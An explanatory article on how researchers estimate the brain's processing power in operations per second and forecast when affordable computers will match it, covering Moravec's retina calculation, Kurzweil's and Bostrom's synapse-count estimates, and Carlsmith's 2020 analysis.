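# Human and computer processing power compared over time

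## The comparison and its units

To compare human and computer processing power, researchers estimate how many elementary operations a second (additions, multiplications and the like) a machine would need to perform in order to do what a human brain does. They then work out when a machine of a given price will perform that many. Forecasts of this kind go back at least to 1974, and most of them follow the same three steps:

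1. Rate the brain. Choose a number of operations per second, B, that would be enough to match what a human brain does. This is the brain estimate.
2. Rate the machine. Find M₀, the operations per second that a fixed sum, usually $1,000 after inflation, buys in a starting year t₀.
3. Extend the trend. Assume that the machine figure keeps doubling every d years, and read off the year in which it reaches B. This is the crossing date.

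In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that he first made the comparison to contradict his adviser John McCarthy, who held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec estimated that they were a million times too slow. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) used the comparison to forecast cheap brain-level machines in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it to argue that the hardware for human-level AI would probably exist by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), made it part of his case for a coming "singularity", a period of technological change too fast for unaided humans to follow, though he called powerful enough hardware necessary but not sufficient.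 *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, gave a 30% chance that hardware as fast and as cheap as a human brain already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. More recent forecasting uses the brain figure differently. Joseph Carlsmith investigated the figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on his result to estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems, which takes far more computation than running them.

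### From a brain estimate to a date

If the machine figure doubles every d years, then in year t it stands at M₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d). Set that equal to B, take logarithms, and the crossing date is

t = t₀ + d × log₂(B/M₀)

where log₂(B/M₀) is the number of doublings that separate the machine from the brain estimate. Suppose B is 10¹⁵ operations a second and M₀ is 10¹³. The machine falls short by a factor of 100. Six doublings multiply its speed by 64 and seven by 128, so the number needed lies in between, at 6.64. With a doubling time of two years, the wait is about 13 years.

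AI Impacts writes the same equation as T = log_R(H/C). C is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys today, H is the number it would have to buy for the hardware to compete with a person who earns $100 an hour, and R is the factor by which hardware improves each year.

Forecasters usually solve the equation by eye, on a chart with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and an upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking. Both Moravec and Kurzweil saw an upward bend in their data. The brain estimate is a horizontal line. On Moravec's chart, where each major vertical division is a thousandfold increase, making the brain estimate ten times larger raises that line by only a third of a division.

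Forecasters felt safe using rough brain estimates because even large errors move the predicted date only a little. A tenfold error in B adds or removes log₂(10) = 3.3 doublings, whatever the size of B. If each doubling takes a year, the crossing date moves by 3.3 years; if it takes 18 months, the date moves by five years, and if it takes two years, by 6.6. Bostrom wrote in a note that raising his upper brain estimate tenfold would add only "three to five years" to the date. Kurzweil also held that errors of several factors of ten shift the prediction little, and estimated that a factor of 100 would shift it by about six years. Both men were writing when computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 to 18 months.

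The reassurance holds for an error of one or two orders of magnitude, but published brain estimates differ by many more. Carlsmith's range of plausible figures, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, spans about 13.3 doublings, or 27 years if each doubling takes two years. Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, compared estimates from about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second to 10²⁵, the highest being for a simulation detailed enough to include the chemistry of the brain's metabolism. At hardware prices then, an hour of brain-level computing would have cost from $3 to $1 trillion. Grace estimated that prices fell tenfold about every four years, so computing at the highest estimate would reach a given price about 46 years after computing at the lowest.

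An error in the doubling time has a different effect, because d multiplies the whole wait. In Bostrom's forecast, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second and the upper brain estimate was 10¹⁷, which leaves 16 doublings. The formula gives 2014 if each doubling takes 12 months and 2022 if it takes 18. (Bostrom's own dates, 2015 and 2024, are slightly later.) Six months' uncertainty about d therefore moves the date by eight years, more than a tenfold error in B would. AI Impacts allowed for a wider spread of growth rates, from 16% to 78% a year. On its least favorable figures for brain and hardware, the machine had to improve 433-fold, which takes 41 years at the slow rate and between ten and eleven at the fast one. Its full published range for the crossing ran from 41 years in the future to 14 years in the past.

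### How fast a computer is

M₀ is uncertain even though computers can be timed, because a computer has no single speed. A tenfold disagreement about M₀ moves the crossing date as far as a tenfold disagreement about B.

The older forecasts count instructions. An instruction is one step of a machine's program, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing or adding two numbers, or jumping to another part of the program. Moravec worked in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Later writers mostly count floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a string of significant digits multiplied by a base raised to some power, as in scientific notation, and one arithmetic operation on a pair of such numbers is one FLOP. FLOP is also used for a total number of operations, and FLOP/s for the number per second. Carlsmith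 cites an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Both figures are totals and don't measure how long the work took.

MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because programs differ in how much of their work is arithmetic. Grace used a relation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real machines, in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. It converts Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a difference of less than two doublings. Kurzweil's unit, "calculations per second" or cps, is less precisely defined, and Grace treated one cps as roughly one FLOP/s. These conversions seem good enough for a forecast that is precise to a decade at best.

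The gap between peak and sustained speed can be much larger. Peak speed is what a machine would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy at every tick of its clock. Sustained speed is what it achieves on an actual problem, and it depends on the problem. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026). TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists it at 2.198 exaFLOP/s on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations and suits such machines well. It reaches only 0.022 exaFLOP/s on HPCG, a benchmark whose calculations leave the processors waiting for data from memory. This is one hundredth of its Linpack speed, and a factor of 100 corresponds to 6.6 doublings in the crossing-date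 formula.

In his brain estimates, Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming that memory and communication are adequate to keep the arithmetic running at full speed. He therefore warns against using the estimates to infer which actual computers could match a brain.

Number precision matters about as much. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers (FP64), which have about 16 decimal digits. Neural networks can use much shorter ones, and a chip can process many short numbers with the time and circuitry that one long number takes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) reports that Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is capable of 0.317 exaFLOP/s in FP64, 20 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 40 in the 4-bit format FP4. The FP4 figure is more than a hundred times the FP64 figure. Brain estimates seldom specify a number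 format, so a forecaster can get an earlier crossing date by counting operations on short numbers.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which are cells that specialize in receiving and sending signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through branches called dendrites and sends signals along a long fiber called the axon. Pumps in its membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage makes a brief jump called a spike.

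The spike travels down the axon to its many endings, each of which meets another cell at a synapse. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage, making that neuron more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with past activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of what researchers mean by learning in the brain. Moravec used a round figure of 100 trillion synapses, about a thousand per neuron.

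Many estimates of the brain's processing power count each spike arriving at a synapse as one or a few operations. Researchers can give an estimate in FLOP/s without assuming that the brain adds and multiplies. Carlsmith assumes only that some number of FLOP/s is enough for a computer to perform the same tasks as the brain, however the brain performs them.

### Which machine

The crossing date also depends on which computer is compared with the brain. Moravec chose a machine costing about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not think their owners would tie up a twenty-million-dollar asset to build "one ersatz-human, when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Grace found the $1,000 threshold puzzlingly low. A $1,000 computer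 that matched the brain, lasted a few years and worked 40 hours a week would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that, so somebody should be willing to build one even if it cost $1 million. Raising the threshold to $1 million makes the crossing date a little over a decade earlier on her price trend.

Bostrom's original calculation concerned the largest existing supercomputer. In a postscript of 2000, he argued instead for measuring how much computing a given sum buys, and suggested $100 million. The choice makes a large difference. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a V100 chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku delivered about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for around $1 billion, which put it 12 doublings ahead in speed. Kurzweil gave separate dates for supercomputers (2010) and personal computers (about 2020) to reach the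 same brain estimate.

By his own account, Moravec based his forecasts on different kinds of machine over the years. In 1974 he imagined an Apollo-scale project that would wire together a million chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s, with no such project in sight, he was thinking of a supercomputer in about 20 years. In the mid-1980s the target became a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s a $1,000 one by about 2030. Over the same period, his brain estimate rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, while the price of the target machine fell by a factor of more than a million. That fall in price helps explain why his dates slipped.

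A few forecasts concern the world's whole stock of computers. Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity, for example, appears to rest on the computation that a year of worldwide spending will buy, according to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. This stock is harder to measure than the speed of one machine. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the 500 supercomputers on the November 2026 TOP500 list together sustain 19.57 exaFLOP/s in FP64, but most new hardware now goes to AI data centers that the list leaves out. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest known AI data centers at the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so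 together those sites could perform more than 10²² a second at full speed. Rising budgets also make both the world's stock and the largest supercomputer grow faster than the performance of a $1,000 computer, so a doubling time for one of these series can't be assumed to apply to another.

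## Estimating the brain from circuits that software can imitate

Researchers can estimate the brain's processing power by starting with a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer program already does. They measure how much computing the program uses and multiply by how many times larger the brain is than that piece. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It is appealing because researchers only need to know what a particular group of neurons achieves, not how neurons compute.

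### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec chose the retina, the paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Light-sensitive cells there pass signals through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image and signals differences in brightness, either between neighboring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion, and Moravec knew from experience roughly what that cost a computer:

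1,000,000 detections per image × 10 images per second × 100 instructions per detection = 10⁹ instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS for the retina. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, but his figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

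Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² a second. In the mid-1980s he made a more careful estimate for a book, starting from the retina because its function was known. Counting switching operations doesn't show how many of them a program would have to reproduce. To copy the retina's function, a program only has to find the same edges and motions, by any method. Kurzweil defended this approach in 2005 with the example of an artificial pancreas. Devices then in trials measured glucose and released insulin without simulating each of the organ's hormone-producing cell clusters.

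Moravec's estimate for the brain rose tenfold because he changed how he scaled up from the retina, not because of new findings about vision or better vision software. He kept the retina's rating at 10⁹ through the later revisions. In the 1980s he scaled by number of neurons and got 10¹³ for the brain. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

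### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec tested his figure on chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or 3 million MIPS, to keep up. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Kasparov and Deep Blue were close to evenly matched, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He took this as support for the retina calculation. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) added that hardly anyone else could reach that efficiency.

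This is very weak support, because the 1/30 comes from dividing Deep Blue's rating by the brain estimate it is supposed to test. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The same match would have implied an efficiency of about 1/3 if Moravec had kept his 1980s figure of 10 million MIPS, and about 1/3,000 if he had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS. He seems to have had little reason to reject either number. He rated human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction a second from a brain that he credited with 10¹⁴, so people can evidently be very inefficient at tasks they didn't evolve for.

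At most, the match is evidence against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS, and only if playing at Kasparov's level requires as much computation as Deep Blue used. Deep Blue relied heavily on raw speed, looking ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. A program that chose more cleverly which positions to examine could play as well with less computation. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper that reviews some of Moravec's earlier ratings, gives 10,000 MIPS for chess at grandmaster level. A grandmaster is weaker than a world champion, but that is still only 1/300 of Deep Blue's rating.

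Moravec also estimated the brain's processing power from its memory. If each of its 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and at that ratio the brain would again come to 100 million MIPS. But the byte per synapse is a guess, and Moravec himself attributed the ratio to customers' preference for machines that work at a human pace, so it need not apply to the brain.

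### Kurzweil's three regions

Kurzweil's 2005 estimate drew on three parts of the nervous system. For the retina, he scaled Moravec's 1,000 MIPS by weight. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal neurons that process the image, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

For hearing, he used the work of Lloyd Watts, whose group wrote software to imitate parts of the auditory system. One cue to the position of a sound is the small difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and got 10¹⁴. (Because 0.1% is a minimum, this is really a ceiling. If the regions held 1% of the neurons, the answer would be 10¹³.)

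His remaining case was a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain's 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

Kurzweil argued that the similar answers corroborated the approach, and then adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative. The agreement depends on his having scaled the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons. If all three are scaled by neurons, using Moravec's count of 100 million for the retina, they come out like this:

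| Region | Software cost (operations per second) | Neurons imitated | Operations per second per neuron | Scaled to 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10 | 10¹² |
| Sound location | 10¹¹ | at least 10⁸ | at most 1,000 | at most 10¹⁴ |
| Cerebellum | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |

These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Scaling by mass doesn't obviously help. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but Carlsmith puts it at about 10% of the brain's mass. At 10⁴ calculations per second per neuron, the cerebellum alone would need 7 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and scaling that up by mass would give 7 × 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

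### Scaling from the retina to the brain

Carlsmith compared several ways to scale up Moravec's figure for the retina:

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Brain estimate (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

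Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the size of a retina. Moravec's ratio implies a volume of 0.015 cubic centimeters. Carlsmith cites figures from Rahul Sarpeshkar (an area of 2,500 square millimeters and an average thickness of 0.16 millimeters) that give 0.4 cubic centimeters, about 25 times as much. The neuron ratio depends on whether one counts the light-sensitive cells, which make up most of the retina's neurons, and on how many neurons the brain has. Ralph Merkle scaled by neurons in *Brain limits* and got a range from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ because his sources put the number of neurons in the brain between 10¹⁰ and 10¹².

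In a 1998 exchange with Moravec, quoted by Carlsmith, Anders Sandberg objected that volumes aren't comparable between tissues with different structures and constraints. He preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can replace a large neuron with several small ones that together use the same energy and materials, and that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. By Moravec's numbers, an average brain neuron does the work of 100 retinal neurons.

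Synapse counts give Moravec some support. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, or ten per neuron, against 1,000 or more per neuron in the brain. If computation happens mainly at synapses, a hundredfold difference between retinal and brain neurons is about right, and volume is a better guide than the number of neurons. However, Carlsmith couldn't tell where the figure of a billion came from.

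Whichever ratio one picks, the retina may not be typical tissue. It has to fit inside the eye and let light through to the cells at the back. It has fewer connections than the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), its signals flow mostly in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience. If learning and feedback take a lot of computation to reproduce, scaling up from the retina gives too low an estimate. Moravec argued that, because vision matters so much for survival, evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, which would make his estimate too high. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other circuits and probably has a hundred cell types. Several other retina researchers were also fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it.

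### Does the program do what the retina does?

Moravec estimated the computation needed for edge and motion detection, but neuroscientists have found that the retina does much more. According to Carlsmith, it anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. It also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, although its spiking neurons can cover only about two at a time. Moravec's figure of ten images a second is also debatable. People stop distinguishing separate frames at about that rate, but he acknowledged that they can see flicker up to about 50 flashes a second.

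A more demanding test is to predict the signals that ganglion cells send. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer neural network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells to natural images. The correlation between its predictions and the recordings was above 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina's own responses. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a different kind of network on primate cells and captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in the cells' responses that isn't noise.

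These networks take far more computation than Moravec's programs, for which he allowed 1,000 instructions a second per ganglion cell. Carlsmith estimates that the network for primate cells uses about 10⁵ FLOP for each time step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s for a single ganglion cell. The salamander network uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict one cell, but additional cells can share nearly all of that computation, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. At these rates, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith's ratios convert to estimates for the whole brain of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

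Carlsmith doubts that the retina's other functions can account for an increase of four or five orders of magnitude. Predicting every spike is a different task from detecting edges, and may be much harder than what seeing requires. The researchers also didn't show that smaller networks would fail. The computation needed per cell depends heavily on how many cells can share one network, and it isn't clear what that number would be in a full-sized retina. His most persuasive comparison is with EfficientNet-B2, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. It processes color images of 224 × 224 pixels, while the retina models process black-and-white images of at most 50 × 50. At ten images a second, it uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses. It probably does some of the retina's work, and it also recognizes objects, which no retina can do.

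In his list of vision programs, Moravec expected 1,000 MIPS, his rating for the retina, to be enough for a robot's coarse three-dimensional awareness of its surroundings, although animals need more than a retina for this.

### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Image classifiers can sort photographs into 1,000 categories with something like human accuracy. (One person, allowed five labels per picture, included the correct one 94.9% of the time.) They also learn features that resemble what neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a trained classifier's features to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, an early stage of processing, and explained 51.6% of the explainable variance. A network they trained directly on neural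 recordings did no better, at 49.8%. Yamins and colleagues (2014) explained about half of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. Bashivan and colleagues (2019) used a network to design images that made neurons in another visual area fire faster than they naturally do.

Ten images a second is a reasonable rate for the comparison. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that networks on the hardware of the time processed an image in about the same time as monkeys and humans, and that the inferior temporal cortex typically responds within 70 to 100 milliseconds.

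EfficientNet-B2, a classifier running at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, does some unknown fraction of the visual cortex's job. Moravec's ratings, as *Natural Language Processing* reports them, make the human visual system a tenth of the brain. If EfficientNet-B2 did everything the visual system does, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If it did a hundredth, the brain would need 10¹³, and if it did a ten-thousandth, 10¹⁵. The neural recordings don't show which figure is closest, because a model can explain half the variance in a set of neurons without doing half their work. People also use vision for more than naming objects, such as judging distance, guiding their hands and following movement.

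A brain estimate made this way also depends on the choice of software, because it is proportional to the computation the program uses. EfficientNet-B2 needs only about a tenth as much computation per image as ResNet-152, an older classifier, so basing the estimate on it instead lowers the result about tenfold and brings the crossing date forward. Such estimates will keep falling as programs improve, and will rise as researchers discover more work that the tissue does. Carlsmith therefore treats a functional estimate as evidence that some amount of computing is enough, never as the minimum.

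He gives this method less weight than counting the brain's parts. He treats the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s isn't much too low, and the retina networks as even weaker evidence that it is much too low. His central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rests mainly on counts of neurons, synapses and spikes. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses that figure as its benchmark for a human mind.

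## Estimating the brain by counting neurons and synapses

The more common way to rate the brain is to count its parts, which doesn't require software that already does some of the brain's work. Researchers estimate how many synapses there are and how often a signal arrives at each one, then decide how much computing each signal calls for:

B = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second at each synapse × operations per signal

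Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, because it rates the brain by the computing needed to model its mechanisms.

In 2001, Kurzweil put in 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The 200 is the product of the last two factors, 200 signals a second and one calculation per signal. Counting only one calculation per signal fits his view that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive and has little to do with processing information. He called the total "conservatively high".

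In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added to his functional estimate of 10¹⁶ a higher one, for simulating the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection. (A neuron responds nonlinearly when two signals that arrive together have more or less effect than their separate effects added up.) For this he allowed 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal:

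10¹¹ × 10³ × 10² × 10³ = 10¹⁹ calculations per second

Other writers used the same formula with different inputs. Bostrom, for example, got his upper estimate of 10¹⁷ by counting five bits per signal as five operations. The table also includes estimates by Robert Freitas (1996) and Max Tegmark (2017), both of which Carlsmith quotes.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Allowance per signal | Result (per second) |
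|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10¹⁰ | 10³ | 10 | 1 bit | 10¹⁴ bits, or about 10¹² operations on 64-bit numbers |
| Bostrom | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10³ | 100 | 5 bits | about 10¹⁷ operations |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed | 10¹¹ | 10³ | 100 | 1,000 calculations | 10¹⁹ calculations |
| Tegmark | 10¹¹ | 10⁴ | 1 | 1 operation | 10¹⁵ operations |

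Carlsmith points out that these estimates share a method, and that if the method is wrong, none of them is reliable. So where the estimates are close to one another, they don't independently confirm each other.

### Replacing the inputs with measured values

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who give a margin of about 8 billion. Using 86 billion hardly changes Kurzweil's result.

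Synapses are harder to count because researchers can see them only with an electron microscope and they start to decay soon after death. Most of the whole-brain figures Carlsmith found lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, and AI Impacts narrows this to between 1.8 × 10¹⁴ and 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Kurzweil's 10¹⁴ is therefore probably too low by a factor of two or three.

The largest correction is to the firing rate. Kurzweil's book, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, assumes that a connection takes five milliseconds to reset. That allows at most 200 signals a second, so Kurzweil used a maximum rate when he should have used an average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living brains mostly show average rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of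 the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them.

Energy use provides a separate check on the firing rate. A neuron uses energy to pump ions back after every spike. Peter Lennie (2003) used this energy requirement to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the human cortex. When he chose inputs that all tend to understate the energy per spike, he still got only 0.94. He calculated that at 1.8 spikes a second per neuron, spiking would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13 it would take more than the whole body uses. Lennie's averages are for the cortex, which has less than a quarter of the brain's neurons. But most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum that seem to have few synapses each, so the cortical rate is reasonable to multiply by the synapse count.

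Starting from Kurzweil's 2001 inputs and keeping each change as the next is made, the estimate moves like this:

| Change | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's inputs | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 86 billion neurons | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 180 to 320 trillion synapses in total | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ to 6.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 signal per second at each synapse | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.1 signals per second at each synapse | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 3.2 × 10¹³ |

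At one signal a second, the brain estimate is about a hundredth of Kurzweil's, a difference of six or seven doublings. His detailed estimate also falls, from 10¹⁹ to 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁷.

### Operations per signal

The remaining factor is the least certain because no one can count it. Its value depends on which details of a signal's effect a model has to reproduce.

On the simplest view, a computer can model a spike's effect with one operation, adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition needn't be very precise either. Studies suggest that a synapse's strength carries between a fraction of a bit and about five bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

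Real synapses do more than multiply a signal by a weight. When a signal arrives, channels in the receiving cell open and then close over several milliseconds, and the timing can affect whether the neuron fires. Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP for these channels, one for the multiplication by the weight, and at least ten for learning, or about 50 per signal. With 240 trillion synapses and five spikes a second, his total is 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Synapses are also unreliable, since a spike releases its chemical messengers only some of the time. That probably adds little to the total, because a computer can imitate this randomness with few operations.

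The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation when no signal is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. If each synapse receives one spike a second, updating at every step raises the estimate a thousandfold.

Experiments haven't settled how much detail is enough. Researchers can't record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, and for most circuits they don't know what task the neurons are performing. They have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

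### The network that imitates one neuron

The formula treats a neuron as little more than a place where signals add up. Some neuroscientists think a neuron's dendrites do much of the computing. In a 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated a single neuron is by measuring how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate it.

"Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks" used artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. The simulation divides the cell into many compartments, each with its own voltage. It received random patterns of spikes at its synapses, and the networks were trained to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the cell would fire. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next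 layer didn't fit well, however wide or deep they were. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at each moment in time, fit well with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor. The NMDA receptor opens its channel only if a chemical messenger has reached it and the membrane around it is already partly excited, so the effect of one signal depends on other recent signals. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

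Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network requires. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiplications. The other six layers take 3.4 million more. The total is roughly 10 million multiplications per millisecond, each followed by an addition, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If all 10¹¹ neurons needed as much, the brain estimate would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 21 doublings above Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵.

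There are good reasons to doubt that the brain needs this much. The researchers called the size of their network an upper bound and expected that a smaller one might work. Their network imitated a simulation, and neuroscientists don't know how closely such simulations match real cells. Their standard was also strict, and a brain may not depend on the exact voltage and millisecond of every spike.

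Simpler models have done well on similar problems. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used a two-layer network to account for 94% of the variance in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of another such model with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear step. These studies make it less likely that modeling every neuron requires a deep network, but they don't refute the larger result because they used different cells and inputs.

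Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a more general argument. Dendrites branch like a tree, and each branch can be thought of as adding up its own inputs and applying one nonlinear step to the sum. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear step takes ten, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOP without branches and 1,120 with ten branches of 100 inputs each. Since a tree can't have more branches of this kind than it has inputs, branching can increase the computation at most about elevenfold. But this limit assumes that the models being compared process every input at every time step. If a model does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives, but has to recompute the branches every millisecond, 100 branches could increase its computation a hundredfold.

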